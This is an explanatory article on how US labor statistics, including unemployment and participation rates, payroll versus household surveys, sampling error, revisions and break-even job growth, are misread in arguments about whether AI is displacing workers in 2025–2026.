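# How employment statistics are misread in the debate over AI and jobs

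## What the main employment statistics count

Employment statistics are estimates of how many people work, how many are looking for work and how many jobs employers pay for. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), a federal agency, publishes the best-known ones every month in a release that journalists call the jobs report. They have become standard evidence in the debate over whether AI is displacing workers, meaning that people are laid off or never hired because AI does the work. Some commentators read a weak month of hiring as displacement, and others read a low unemployment rate as proof that there is none. Both sides also quote figures that aren't counts, such as researchers' scores for how much of an occupation AI could do, or forecasts for 2030. Much of the confusion is about what each number counts and what it is a share of.

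### Three groups and three rates

The official figures start from the civilian noninstitutional population aged 16 and over, or the "adult population" for short. It includes students and retired people but excludes members of the armed forces and people in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. Each month, Census Bureau interviewers ask a sample of these adults about their work and job search in one week, usually the week containing the 12th. This survey, called the Current Population Survey or household survey, sorts each adult into one of three groups based on the answers. *The Employment Situation* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics' jobs report for October, gives the definitions.

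People are employed if, during the survey week, they did any paid work, worked in their own business or farm, or worked at least 15 hours unpaid in a family business or farm. People off sick or on vacation still count as employed. People are unemployed if they had no work that week, were available for it, and had actively looked for a job in the previous four weeks. People on temporary layoff who expect their employer to call them back do not need to have looked. Everyone else is outside the labor force. Receiving unemployment benefits does not affect how a person is classified.

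People count as employed even if they work only a few hours a week, while people without work generally count as unemployed only if they are looking for it. A translator whose hours drop from forty a week to five because clients use AI is still employed, though she may be included in a separate count of people who work part time and would prefer full-time jobs, which was 4.8 million in October. If she loses all her work and doesn't look for more, she is not counted as unemployed.

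The employed and the unemployed together make up the labor force, which gives three rates:

- The unemployment rate is unemployed people divided by the labor force.
- The participation rate is the labor force divided by the adult population.
- The employment-population ratio, which some writers call the employment rate, is employed people divided by the adult population.

In October 2026 the adult population was 275.7 million. Of these, 163.6 million had jobs, 7.1 million were unemployed and 105.0 million were outside the labor force. The unemployment rate was 4.1 percent, the participation rate was 61.9 percent and the employment-population ratio was 59.3 percent. Only about 6.0 million of those outside the labor force wanted a job.

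The rates are tied together. Every employed person is a member of the labor force who is not unemployed, so the employed share of the labor force is one minus the unemployment rate. Multiply that by the labor force's share of all adults and the result is the employed share of all adults:

employment-population ratio = participation rate × (1 − unemployment rate)

The employment-population ratio equals the participation rate multiplied by the share of the labor force that is employed. In November 2026, participation was 61.8 percent and unemployment was 4.0 percent, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which collects its figures automatically from BLS. Multiplying 0.618 by 0.96 gives 0.593, which matches the published ratio of 59.3 percent. The ratio can therefore fall because people leave the labor force or because more of the people in it can't find work. The unemployment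 rate rises reliably only in the second case.

### A worked example with 1,000 adults

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 adults, 595 have jobs and 25 are looking for work. The table shows how four different events would each change the numbers in the first row.

| Event | Employed | Looking | Outside the labor force | Unemployment rate | Participation rate | Employment-population ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
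| Starting point | 595 | 25 | 380 | 4.0% | 62.0% | 59.5% |
| Ten workers lose their jobs to AI and look for new ones | 585 | 35 | 380 | 5.6% | 62.0% | 58.5% |
| Ten workers lose their jobs to AI and stop looking | 585 | 25 | 390 | 4.1% | 61.0% | 58.5% |
| Ten workers retire and nobody replaces them | 585 | 25 | 390 | 4.1% | 61.0% | 58.5% |
| Ten job seekers give up looking | 595 | 15 | 390 | 2.5% | 61.0% | 59.5% |

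If the displaced workers look for new jobs, the unemployment rate rises sharply, to 5.6 percent. If they stop looking, it rises only to 4.1 percent, because the number of unemployed people stays at 25 while the labor force shrinks from 620 to 610. The job loss then appears in the other two rates, which each fall by one percentage point.

The figures in every column are the same whether AI displaces ten people or ten people retire and are not replaced, so nobody can tell from the totals alone which happened. Both can also be true. If employers leave the retirees' posts empty because AI now does the work, that is displacement too, and the figures are still the same.

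When ten job seekers stop looking for work, the unemployment rate falls to 2.5 percent even though no one has found a job. *Good news and bad news about U.S. labor force participation* (Gould, Glynn and colleagues, 2025) describes this effect as mechanical and warns that the unemployment rate can make a weak labor market look stronger than it is.

Economists often look separately at prime-age adults, those aged 25 to 54, because few of them are students or retired. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *What's Behind the Sharp Drop in Labor Force Participation?* (2026), about 84 percent of prime-age adults participate in the labor force, compared with about 19 percent of people aged 65 and over. Overall participation therefore falls as the population ages, even if people of any given age behave the same as before. This is a composition effect, a change in an average caused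 by changes in the sizes of the groups. Gould and colleagues point out that high participation could mean a strong economy, or that very old and disabled people can't afford to stop working.

### The household survey and the payroll survey

The headline jobs number comes from a different source, the Current Employment Statistics survey, or payroll survey. Each month, BLS collects payroll records from about 119,000 businesses and government agencies with roughly 622,000 worksites, which account for about 26 percent of all nonfarm payroll jobs. The household survey is much smaller, covering about 60,000 eligible households. Its response rate was 67.4 percent in June 2025, down from 73.7 percent in February 2022, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding Statistical Significance in Monthly Unemployment Data* (2026).

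The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Comparing employment from the BLS household and payroll surveys* explains that the household survey counts people and the payroll survey counts jobs. A nurse on the payrolls of two hospitals is therefore one employed person but two jobs. The payroll survey leaves out nearly all farm workers, people who work for private households, unpaid family workers and self-employed people whose businesses are unincorporated. If a company lays off an illustrator and she goes freelance, she drops out of the payroll count, but the household survey still counts her as employed.

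The payroll survey breaks down employment by industry, while the household survey breaks it down by age, sex, race and education. The household survey also groups unemployed people by how they became unemployed. In October 2026, about 3.2 million had lost a job or finished a temporary one, 766,000 had quit, and 3.1 million were entering or returning to the labor force. None of these categories records whether AI or anything else caused a job loss.

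Because payroll and unemployment figures come from different sources, they can suggest opposite conclusions about the job market. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). In the same month, the unemployment rate fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, wrote that the rate fell for "the wrong reason", because the labor force had shrunk by about 178,000. He also quoted an economist, Carl Weinberg, who called the report "awesomely strong".

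### Sampling error

Much of this may be noise, because both surveys use samples and a different sample would have given a somewhat different result. BLS publishes how large a change must be to be statistically significant at the 90 percent level, which loosely means too large to attribute to sampling chance. For the monthly payroll change, that threshold is about 122,000 jobs. November's loss of 6,000 is therefore compatible with anything from a loss of 128,000 to a gain of 116,000. Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026) reports that BLS described payrolls as "essentially unchanged".

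The margins for the household survey are wider. These are the changes needed for significance as of October 2026, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Statistical summary table*:

| Measure | Over one month | Over three months | Over nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.21 point | 0.25 point | 0.27 point |
| Participation rate | 0.24 point | 0.32 point | 0.37 point |
| Employment-population ratio | 0.25 point | 0.33 point | 0.38 point |
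| Employed people | 683,000 | 905,000 | 1,040,000 |
| Labor force | 673,000 | 878,000 | 1,010,000 |

*BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) puts November's fall in the unemployment rate at 0.11 percentage point before rounding. That is about half the change needed for statistical significance, and a labor force change of 178,000 is about a quarter of the change needed for that measure. So both the fall and Rainey's explanation of it may reflect only sampling error. Between January 2024 and March 2026, only two monthly changes in the unemployment rate were statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate*.

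Longer comparisons are more reliable because a real trend adds up from month to month while the margin of error grows only slowly. Participation rose by 0.49 point between July and October 2026, well above the 0.32-point margin for a three-month change, although none of the three monthly changes reached the one-month margin of 0.24 point. For the unemployment rate, the St. Louis Fed economists suggest looking for sustained moves of at least 0.3 point over three months.

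A change that is not statistically significant may still be real. A quarter of a percentage point on the employment-population ratio is almost 700,000 people. If half a million workers lost their jobs to AI in one month and stopped looking for work, the household survey alone might not distinguish the loss from noise. The payroll survey probably would, if other hiring did not offset the loss, but it would not show why the jobs were lost.

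### Revisions and population controls

BLS publishes its first payroll estimate before all the employers in the sample have reported, then revises it in each of the next two months. It also recalculates the seasonal adjustment, which removes regular swings such as the drop of about 20 percent in education payrolls at the end of the spring term. The estimate for September 2026 began as a gain of 29,000, rose to 60,000 a month later and ended at 3,000. The spread between these estimates is well within the sampling margin.

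Once a year BLS makes a larger correction, the benchmark revision, which replaces its March estimate with a nearly complete count from unemployment insurance tax records. The revision in BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* lowered the number of jobs in March 2025 by 862,000, or 0.5 percent. A small error in the number of jobs can be a very large error in job growth. With the revised data, growth over 2025 came to 181,000 jobs instead of 584,000, as the National Association of Home Builders' *Job Growth Starts Year on Strong Note* (2026) reported. Revisions this large are unusual. The preliminary revision for March 2026 is a reduction of 79,000, according to BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026).

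The household survey has no such benchmark for employment. Its weak point is the population controls, the Census Bureau estimates of the size and makeup of the adult population that BLS uses to weight the answers. BLS brings in updated estimates each January and normally doesn't revise earlier months, so a comparison that crosses a January can show a jump caused only by the new estimates. The January 2026 update lowered the participation rate by 0.4 percentage point and did not affect the unemployment rate, according to BLS's *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects*. Rainey wrote that the labor force had shrunk by a million over the year to November 2026. Berger used the experimental series, which applies the new population estimates to earlier years, and found that the labor force had grown by 337,000.

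### Levels, rates and flows

That million is a level, meaning a number of people, and levels are easy to misuse in comparisons over long periods. A country with a growing population will regularly set records for the number of people in work and the number outside the labor force, sometimes in the same year. Rates account for population growth, though a change in the age mix can still affect them.

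A change in a rate can be given in percentage points or in percent, and it is easy to misread one as the other. A fall in participation from 62.0 to 61.0 percent is a drop of one percentage point, or 1.6 percent. The two figures differ much more when the rate is small. A rise in unemployment from 4.0 to 5.0 percent is an increase of one percentage point, or 25 percent. Both descriptions are correct, but a writer can make the change seem more alarming by giving only the percent increase.

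Nearly all the headline changes are also net changes. The number of unemployed people fell by 41,000 in October 2026, but 2.17 million of those unemployed that month had been unemployed for less than five weeks. Roughly as many others must have left unemployment, by finding work or by giving up the search. Economists call these movements in and out gross flows. Displacement is a gross flow. If AI eliminates 100,000 jobs in a month when hospitals add 100,000, the net change in payrolls is zero. For the unemployment rate, the right benchmark for a net change in jobs is break-even job growth, the monthly number of new jobs that keeps the rate constant, rather than zero.

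### Exposure estimates, projections and forecasts

A survey result, even a noisy one, measures something that has already happened, whereas an exposure estimate gives the share of an occupation's tasks or skills that AI could perform or speed up. Exposure estimates usually include no date and no prediction of how employers will respond. If AI can speed up half of an accountant's tasks, an accounting firm might employ fewer accountants, or cut its prices and take on more clients.

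A projection calculates what would follow from a set of assumptions, such as what the participation rate would be in 2035 if the rate for each age group stayed at today's level while the population aged. It is only as reliable as those assumptions, and the people who make it need not expect them to hold.

A conditional forecast is what someone expects if a stated scenario comes true. Suppose a forecaster expects participation of 55 percent if AI advances very fast and 61 percent otherwise, and gives the fast scenario a 20 percent chance. Her overall expectation is 0.2 × 55 + 0.8 × 61, or 59.8 percent. A headline saying that she expects participation to fall to 55 percent would present an outcome she thinks is unlikely as her overall forecast.

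## The 2026 fall in US labor force participation

When displaced workers stop looking for jobs, the participation rate falls while the unemployment rate barely changes. Participation stayed between 62.4 and 62.7 percent from early 2023 to late 2025. Axios' *Aging U.S. demographics jolt labor market data* reported that it had fallen to 61.5 percent by June 2026 and 61.4 percent by July, the lowest since 1976 outside the pandemic. Each percentage point is about 2.75 million adults.

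The number of adults outside the labor force reached a record 105.8 million in June, and July's lower participation rate implies about 106 million. Participation then partly recovered, reaching 61.8 percent in November, which implies roughly 105.3 million people outside the labor force.

### The "giving up" reading

Some commentators concluded that Americans were giving up on work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘More fizzle than sparkle’*, quoted Jeffrey Roach, chief economist at LPL Financial, who calculated that 2.5 million people had dropped out of the labor force since the year before. Roach thought the rise in the number of people outside the labor force, to 105.8 million, was "most likely due to folks giving up looking for work" and called it a concerning trend. Mike Reid, head of US economics at RBC, called the departure of 720,000 people from the labor force in June a "massive exodus",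 but thought that either retirements or discouraged job seekers could explain it, according to a CNBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Labor Force Participation Rate Falls To Lowest In 50 years*.

No prominent economist or official appears to have blamed AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Unemployment improved — because thousands of workers disappeared. Where did they go?* comes closest. Drawing partly on Sara Estep of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, it suggests that technology may be making entry-level jobs harder for teenagers and young adults to get, with kiosks replacing cashiers and AI screening tools favoring experienced applicants. According to Business Report's *The US workforce is shrinking in plain sight*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal article, some older workers left amid "technological disruption".

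Joe Brusuelas, chief economist at the consulting firm RSM US, treated AI adoption as a result of falling participation rather than its cause. He told clients that businesses short of workers would have to turn to AI, HR Dive reported. Laura Ullrich of the Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, said that demographics outweighed AI in every version of her team's labor force model. *Labor force participation falls to 61.5%* (Gioino, 2026) also quoted her doubting that many AI agents were yet doing work that people used to do.

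The figure still matters to the AI debate because anyone who believes that 2.5 million people gave up on work in a single year will look for a cause, and AI is an obvious candidate.

### Splitting the fall by age

Alexander Bick, an economist at the St. Louis Fed, worked out how much of the fall between December 2025 and June 2026 came from changes in people's behavior at a given age, and how much from changes in the estimated age mix. Overall participation (P) is an average of the participation rates of the age groups (p), weighted by each group's share of the adult population (s). Bick splits the change in P as follows:

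ΔP = Σ s × Δp + Σ (p − P) × Δs(revision) + Σ (p − P) × Δs(trend)

Here Δ is the change from December to June, and Σ is the sum over four age groups. Without a Δ, s, p and P are averages of their December and June values. The first sum is the effect of changes within age groups, the second is the effect of the new population controls that BLS introduced for January, and the third is the effect of ordinary aging.

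The formula multiplies each change in share by p − P because a growing group lowers the average only if its own rate is below average. Among people aged 65 and over, participation averaged 18.9 percent, against 62.0 percent for all adults. Their share of the adult population rose by 0.84 percentage point. Multiplying the gap of −43.1 points by 0.0084 gives −0.36, so the growing share of older people lowered overall participation by 0.36 percentage point, even though people in that age group became slightly more likely to work or look for work.

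The same calculation for every group, using Bick's data, gives these results, in percentage points except for the average share:

| Age group | Average share | Change in rate | Effect on P | Average rate minus P | Change in share | Effect on P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | 14.4% | −0.27 | −0.04 | −6.7 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| 25–54 | 47.6% | −0.47 | −0.22 | +21.5 | −0.55 | −0.12 |
| 55–64 | 14.8% | −0.68 | −0.10 | +4.5 | −0.25 | −0.01 |
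| 65 and over | 23.2% | +0.13 | +0.03 | −43.1 | +0.84 | −0.36 |
| Total | | | −0.33 | | | −0.49 |

Together the two effects produce a fall of 0.82 percentage point. The published fall was slightly larger, at 0.90 point, because BLS seasonally adjusts the overall rate separately, so the adjusted groups don't add up to it exactly.

Bick separated the effect of the new controls from ordinary aging by extending each group's 2025 trend into 2026 and attributing January's departure from that trend to the controls. By this estimate, the controls account for 0.35 percentage points of the fall, or 43 percent, and aging for 0.14 points, or 16 percent. The remaining 41 percent comes from changes within age groups, nearly all of them in June. Only this part could reflect people giving up on finding work.

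### Why participation in 2025 was overstated

Each person in the household survey represents a couple of thousand others, and the Census Bureau weights the responses so that the sample matches its population estimates by age, sex, race and Hispanic ethnicity. If those estimates include too many men in their forties and too few women in their seventies, the survey will overstate participation even if everyone answers accurately.

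Before 2026, the Census Bureau's population estimates used a "blended base", which took the total population from the 2020 Census but took characteristics such as age and sex from other sources. For 2026, the Bureau switched to the census's own data on those characteristics and also lowered its estimate of net immigration. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026) calculates the December 2025 figures twice, once with each set of estimates. The new estimates have 1.5 million fewer men, mostly aged 25 to 54, and 1.3 million more women, particularly aged 65 and over.

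With no change in the interviews or the answers, the total adult population fell by only 231,000, but the labor force shrank by 1.4 million, the number of people outside it rose by 1.2 million, and participation dropped from 62.1 to 61.7 percent before seasonal adjustment.

The January 2026 update changed the age mix unusually sharply, but nothing looked odd in the population total, where the effects of these updates usually show. The January 2025 update, for example, added about 3 million people, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *The Other Big Jobs Revision That Matters This Year* (2026). Bick found that the 2026 update changed the share of people aged 65 and over by 0.62 percentage points, compared with at most 0.14 in each of the three previous January updates.

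BLS put the whole correction into January 2026, although the errors had been accumulating since April 2020. The published rates for 2025 were therefore too high, and part of the later fall came from the correction. The size of the error in earlier years is less certain. BLS lacks the detail to date the change in composition precisely, so for its experimental series it assumes that the change applied equally in every month back to April 2020.

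BLS published two participation rates for January 2026. It first reported 62.5 percent, using old population estimates because the 2025 government shutdown had delayed the new ones. In March it revised the rate to 62.1 percent.

Roach's comparison with the year before spans this break. The new controls added about 1.2 million people to the count of those outside the labor force, nearly half of the 2.5 million who had supposedly dropped out.

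The update also helps explain the fall in men's participation, which reached 66.8 percent in July, a record low outside the peak of the pandemic. The economist Stephen Moore then told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he had no good explanation for why fewer men were working. The new controls alone had lowered the December rate for men from 67.3 to 66.8 percent. The December figures are not seasonally adjusted, so the match with July's rate is partly coincidence, but the new controls produced half a point of the apparent decline without any change in men's behavior.

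The National Restaurant Association's *Potential workers on the sidelines* makes a bigger mistake. It reports that the civilian labor force fell by almost 5 million in the year to March 2026, from 128.69 million to 123.84 million, but the US labor force is about 170 million. The figures appear to cover White workers only, and the new controls cut that group's labor force by 4.86 million, which would account for the entire drop. One reason for that cut is that the 2020 Census recorded many more people as multiracial, and BLS does not include multiracial people in its figures for White workers. An automated news summary, Particle News' *US labor force participation falls to 61.9%*, repeated the numbers as the size of the whole labor force.

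The January break can also make the labor market look better than it is. Published participation rose by 0.3 point in January 2022, and the Atlanta Fed's *Assessing recent labor market improvement* (2022) attributes the whole rise to that year's population controls. Anyone who read the rise as a recovery made the same mistake as in 2026, but in the opposite direction.

### How the answer depends on the period

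The share of the decline that composition explains varies widely with the starting and ending months. In the table, composition includes both aging and the new controls. The estimate for July 2025 to July 2026 comes from *The labor force participation decline is mostly aging and elderly retirement*, published by Employ America, a think tank that studies the labor market. The other estimates come from Bick.

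| Period | Fall in participation | Part due to composition |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to May 2026 | 0.56 point | 0.47 point |
| June 2026 alone | 0.3 point | almost none |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | 0.82 point | 0.49 point |
| July 2025 to July 2026 | 0.80 point | 0.55 point |
| June 2019 to June 2026 | 1.5 points | 1.7 points |

Aging lowers participation by about 0.02 percentage points a month, which is too little to notice in any one jobs report but adds up to about a quarter of a point each year. Over seven years, the changing age mix explains more than the whole decline, because participation within age groups rose slightly on balance.

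Counting missing workers from the overall participation rate is misleading because the population has aged. RealClearMarkets' *Searching for America's Missing Workers, Old and Young* (2026) compares a pre-pandemic rate of 63.3 percent with 61.8 percent in 2026 and concludes that the labor force has about four million fewer people than it would have had at the old rate. But Bick's estimates imply that if each age group had kept its 2019 rate, the labor force in June 2026 would have been about half a million people smaller than it was.

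Comparisons over this many years depend on how researchers handle the breaks in the data. *Harmonized Population and Labor Force Statistics*, a Federal Reserve working paper, reweights five decades of the household survey to remove the January jumps. It finds a "notably larger" labor force shortfall after the pandemic than the official series shows.

The choice of age groups also affects how much of the fall is attributed to aging. Employ America used narrow age bands, which are available only without seasonal adjustment. It says that with the broader, seasonally adjusted groups, changes in age composition would explain less of the fall, and falling participation among people over 55 would explain more. This is because a group as wide as "55 and over" doesn't capture the considerable aging within it.

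### The June fall and what followed

The June figures are the best evidence that the fall in participation is worrying. The rate among prime-age adults fell by about 0.6 percentage points in one month. Bick found that, outside the early months of the pandemic, the last monthly change of that size was in January 1968. He called it "the genuinely concerning number in this year's data". The rate among people aged 55 to 64 fell by a similar amount, but that group is smaller and its rate has changed that much before.

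In January, prime-age participation was at its highest in nearly 25 years, according to Employ America's *Labor market recap January 2026* (2026). In June it fell to 83.3 percent, about where it had been for most of 2023 to 2025. Bick suggested watching the next few reports. If the rate settled, the June fall was probably a correction, but if it kept falling, people's behavior was probably changing.

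Fanzeres (2026) reported in *Fewer Americans Are Working or Looking for a Job* that the prime-age participation rate rose by 0.1 point in July, which stopped the fall but was hardly a recovery. For later months, Berger reported a related measure, the share of prime-age adults with jobs. It was 80.7 percent in both October and November, only 0.2 point below its January high. Prime-age participation may have fallen by more than 0.2 point if unemployment in the group also fell. But if large numbers of prime-age workers had lost their jobs and stopped looking for work, the share with jobs should have dropped noticeably.

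Overall participation recovered by about half a percentage point between July and October. Aging can't have caused the rise, since it pushes the rate down, and BLS introduced no new controls in those months. Either people of a given age became more likely to work or look for work, or the summer figures were too low. Veronica Clark, an economist at Citigroup, had raised the second possibility in Fanzeres's article. Participation had also weakened in the summer of 2025 and rebounded in the fall, which suggests that the seasonal adjustment was not removing the whole summer pattern.

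By November, participation was 0.6 point below its level the previous December. The new controls account for 0.35 point of that, and eleven months of aging at Bick's pace account for a little over 0.2 point. That leaves almost none of the fall to be explained by changes within age groups. The estimate is rough because the sampling error is a few tenths of a point.

Interviewers also ask people outside the labor force whether they want a job. The number who said yes fell from 6.2 million in May to 5.9 million in July, according to Axios, while participation was dropping fastest. It should have risen if workers had been giving up in large numbers. In October, 6.0 million said yes, but only 448,000 of them were discouraged workers, the official term for people who want a job and have looked in the past year but have stopped because they believe there is none for them. Discouraged workers made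 up less than half a percent of everyone outside the labor force.

This evidence can miss people who retire because AI displaced them. A 62-year-old bookkeeper whose employer replaces her with software may decide to retire and tell the interviewer that she doesn't want a job. The survey would correctly count her as retired, but it would not record that AI had displaced her.

### Early retirement and immigration

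Many economists thought older people were retiring early because rising share prices had made them richer. Participation among people aged 55 and over fell from 37.9 percent in December to 36.9 percent in July, and Fortune's *The stock market may be doing so well* (2026) linked this drop to the strong stock market. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, described baby boomers as leaving their jobs "in droves". Bank of America economists made a similar argument, citing a rise of more than 35 percent in the S&P 500 share index over two years.

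The economist Jed Kolko disagreed. In April he attributed the fall among people over 55 entirely to demographics, as Axios' *Fewer and fewer older Americans are working* (2026) reported. The largest baby boom cohorts are now 65 to 69, so the 55-and-over group is getting older.

Bick's table can be used to check this for December to June. The combined participation rate of his two oldest groups, people aged 55 to 64 and people aged 65 and over, fell from 37.9 to 37.1 percent. Over the same months, the older group grew from 60.4 to 61.6 percent of the combined population. Because its participation rate is almost 48 points lower than the younger group's, this shift alone lowered the combined rate by 0.6 point, about three quarters of the fall. Part of the shift came from the January revision. The remaining 0.2 point came from lower participation among people aged 55 to 64, most of it in June,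 after Kolko wrote. Kolko was therefore largely right, but "entirely" was no longer accurate by the summer.

Retirement at older ages may still have risen somewhat. Employ America attributes 0.11 point of the fall in overall participation over the year to July to lower participation among people aged 65 and over. That is a real change in behavior, but it is small compared with the 0.55 point from the age mix, and the figure does not show whether share prices were the reason.

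Immigration could lower participation in two ways. One is through a fall in the immigrant share of the population, because immigrants are more likely than people born in the United States to be in the labor force. Ullrich gave the rates as 66.3 and 61.6 percent. That gap is small enough that if the foreign-born share of the adult population fell by a full percentage point, overall participation would drop by only about 0.05 point.

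The other possibility is that immigrants stay in the country but stop working or looking for work because they fear arrest. The Atlanta Fed's *Digging deeper into declining labor force participation* (2025) raises this as a possible "chilling" effect. It finds that lower participation among immigrants who had been in the country at least five years was contributing increasingly to the decline. A chilling effect would appear in Bick's figures as a change within age groups, and so would AI displacement. Such an effect is also hard to measure because the population controls don't cover place of birth, so nothing corrects the sample if it contains too few immigrants.

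Shruti Mishra, an economist at Bank of America, told Fanzeres that weak hiring could also be a reason for the fall in participation, but probably not the biggest one.

### An older record and a falling graduate employment rate

Headlines about record numbers outside the labor force long predate the current AI debate. Worthy News' *Record 93,626,000 Americans Not in Labor Force* is a repost of a 2015 story from the conservative site CNS News. The number is correct. It is the adult population of 250.7 million minus the 157.0 million in the labor force, and it includes every retired person and every student who neither had a job nor was looking for one.

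The number of people outside the labor force rose by about 12 million between June 2015 and June 2026, to 105.8 million. The adult population grew by more than 24 million over the same period. If the share outside the labor force had stayed at its 2015 level, population growth alone would have added about 9 million people to that number, so a new record was likely whatever happened to the job market.

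J.W. Mason, an economics professor, applied the 1999 participation rate for each age group and sex to the then-current population and concluded that most of the decline since 1999 reflected a weak economy. Calculated Risk's *A comment on labor force participation* (2016) rejects the method and attributes most of the decline to demographics and long-running trends. Holding age constant removes the effect of aging but doesn't show that the rest of the decline has a single or recent cause. Likewise, the 41 percent of the 2026 fall that Bick attributes to changes within age groups could include young people staying in school longer and immigrants avoiding work, as well as any displacement by AI.

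A fall in the employment-population ratio of college graduates can more easily look like white-collar displacement by AI, because many graduates do office work that AI can help with. Baker (2026), in *Six Takeaways from the November Jobs Report*, notes that this ratio fell by 1.3 percentage points in two years. The official figures for graduates cover everyone aged 25 and over, with no upper limit, so a retired lawyer of 80 lowers the ratio as much as an unemployed programmer of 30. Baker thinks the drop is "likely due largely to retiring baby boomers".

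He doesn't break the figure down by age, but the size is plausible. In two years, aging and the January 2026 controls together raised the share of adults aged 65 and over by roughly 1.6 points. Participation in that age group is about 65 points lower than among prime-age adults. If graduates aged at the same pace, and the gap between older and younger graduates was similar, their employment ratio would fall by about one point. Graduate unemployment is also consistent with aging. It was 2.4 percent in November, the lowest since January 2025, so most graduates without jobs were not looking for work. Displacement could explain some of the remaining 0.3 point, but checking that would require figures for working-age graduates.

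## Weak US job growth in 2025 and 2026

Falling participation also lowers the number of new jobs the economy needs, which affects how to read a month of weak hiring. On December 4, 2026, for example, BLS reported a loss of 6,000 jobs in November and cut its estimates for September and October by a combined 78,000. Yet unemployment fell to 4.0 percent, the lowest since January 2025. Weinberg called the report "awesomely strong", while Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, called it "shockingly weak", as Rainey also noted.

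The figures do not suggest a large loss of jobs. The household survey found 22,000 more people in work than in October, according to Lichtenberg's *‘Welcome to the new zero’* (2026). The number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million over the year, according to Carbonaro's *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026). The labor force grew by about 0.3 million over the same period on the adjusted series that Berger used, rather than shrinking by a million. With 0.9 million fewer people unemployed, that means about 1.2 million more had jobs. The margin of error on a change over a year is around a million, so the true gain could be much smaller.

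The labor market isn't booming either. In November, 28 percent of unemployed people had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, which Laura Ullrich of the Indeed Hiring Lab called the highest share outside a recession since 1950. Hourly pay rose 3.0 percent over the year, less than prices. Baker is more hopeful about pay because it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent between the summer and the fall. Still, employers are hiring few people, which is hard on the unemployed, although low layoffs benefit people who already have jobs.

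### Claims that AI explains the weak growth

St. Onge and Antoni (2026), in *Why aren't employers hiring right now?*, note that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter while adding only about 50,000 jobs a month, which they call "basically flat in an economy of 330 million people". They suggest that companies are putting off hiring because AI lets them do more with the staff they have. They also imply that a forecast gain of 70,000 jobs is weak because it is less than population growth, but that comparison doesn't by itself show weakness.

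Other claims compare employment with an earlier trend. Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, projected white-collar employment in 2026 from its growth between 2005 and 2019. Actual employment was 1.5 million below the projection. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, wrote that AI "may be to blame", but reported the researchers' caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed.

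The asset manager PIMCO finds it "particularly plausible" that AI is playing a role, because hiring has weakened most among younger and more educated workers. Michael Gapen, chief US economist at Morgan Stanley, expects AI disruption and tighter monetary policy to keep hiring subdued in 2027, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI boom hits its ‘final stages’ as Anthropic goes public*.

Whether 50,000 new jobs a month is weak growth depends on how many the economy needed. Neither the total population of 330 million nor the trend from years when the labor force was growing faster measures that need.

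### Deriving break-even job growth

Break-even job growth follows from the definitions of the three rates. With E for employment, N for the adult population, p for the participation rate and u for the unemployment rate:

E = N × p × (1 − u)

For u to stay constant, employment must change each month by approximately:

ΔE = (1 − u) × (p × ΔN + N × Δp)

The term p × ΔN is the number of people that population growth adds to the labor force, and N × Δp is the number that a change in participation adds or removes.

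Suppose the adult population is 270 million and grows by 100,000 a month, with participation constant at 62 percent. The labor force then grows by 62,000 a month, and keeping unemployment at 4 percent takes about 60,000 new jobs a month. Now suppose aging lowers participation by 0.25 percentage point a year, or about 0.021 point a month. That removes about 56,000 people from the labor force each month, so it grows by less than 6,000, and break-even job growth drops to about 5,500. This small decline in participation cuts the number of jobs needed by about nine tenths because it applies to all 270 million adults, while population growth adds only 100,000 a month.

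The actual figures for October 2026 give a similar result. The adult population grew by 128,000 that month, to 275.7 million. With participation at 61.9 percent, unemployment at 4.1 percent and the same rate of aging, break-even job growth, the number of new jobs needed to hold unemployment steady, comes to about 21,000. A gain of 70,000 is less than population growth, as St. Onge and Antoni say, but more than three times the break-even number.

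### Published estimates

Economists disagree about how many new jobs are needed each month to keep the unemployment rate steady, mainly because they disagree about immigration and labor force participation. *Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue*, by Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou, published by the Dallas Fed, estimates that the number fell from about 250,000 in 2023 to roughly zero in late 2025. It uses immigration court records to calculate that 55,000 more unauthorized immigrants left the country than entered it each month in the second half of 2025.

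The St. Louis Fed's *Breakeven Employment Growth* (Bick, 2026) estimates breakeven growth at 15,000 to 87,000 jobs a month. The low end assumes a net loss of 77,000 immigrants a month, and the high end assumes a net gain of 48,000. *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth* (Murray and Vidangos, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, puts the figure near zero.

Employ America's *estimating implied breakeven nonfarm payroll growth using the household survey* calculates breakeven growth without immigration estimates. It subtracts from actual payroll growth the part that came from changes in the employment rate within each demographic group, and adjusts for differences between the two surveys. The remainder is the job growth that would have kept those rates constant. Lichtenberg compiled the Bank of America and Oxford Economics estimates in the table.

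| Estimate | Period | Jobs a month |
|---|---|---|
| Cheremukhin and colleagues, participation following its recent trend | August to December 2025 | −3,000 |
| Cheremukhin and colleagues, participation constant | End of 2025 | 30,000 |
| Employ America | Late 2025 | 10,000 |
| Murray and Vidangos | 2026 | Near zero |
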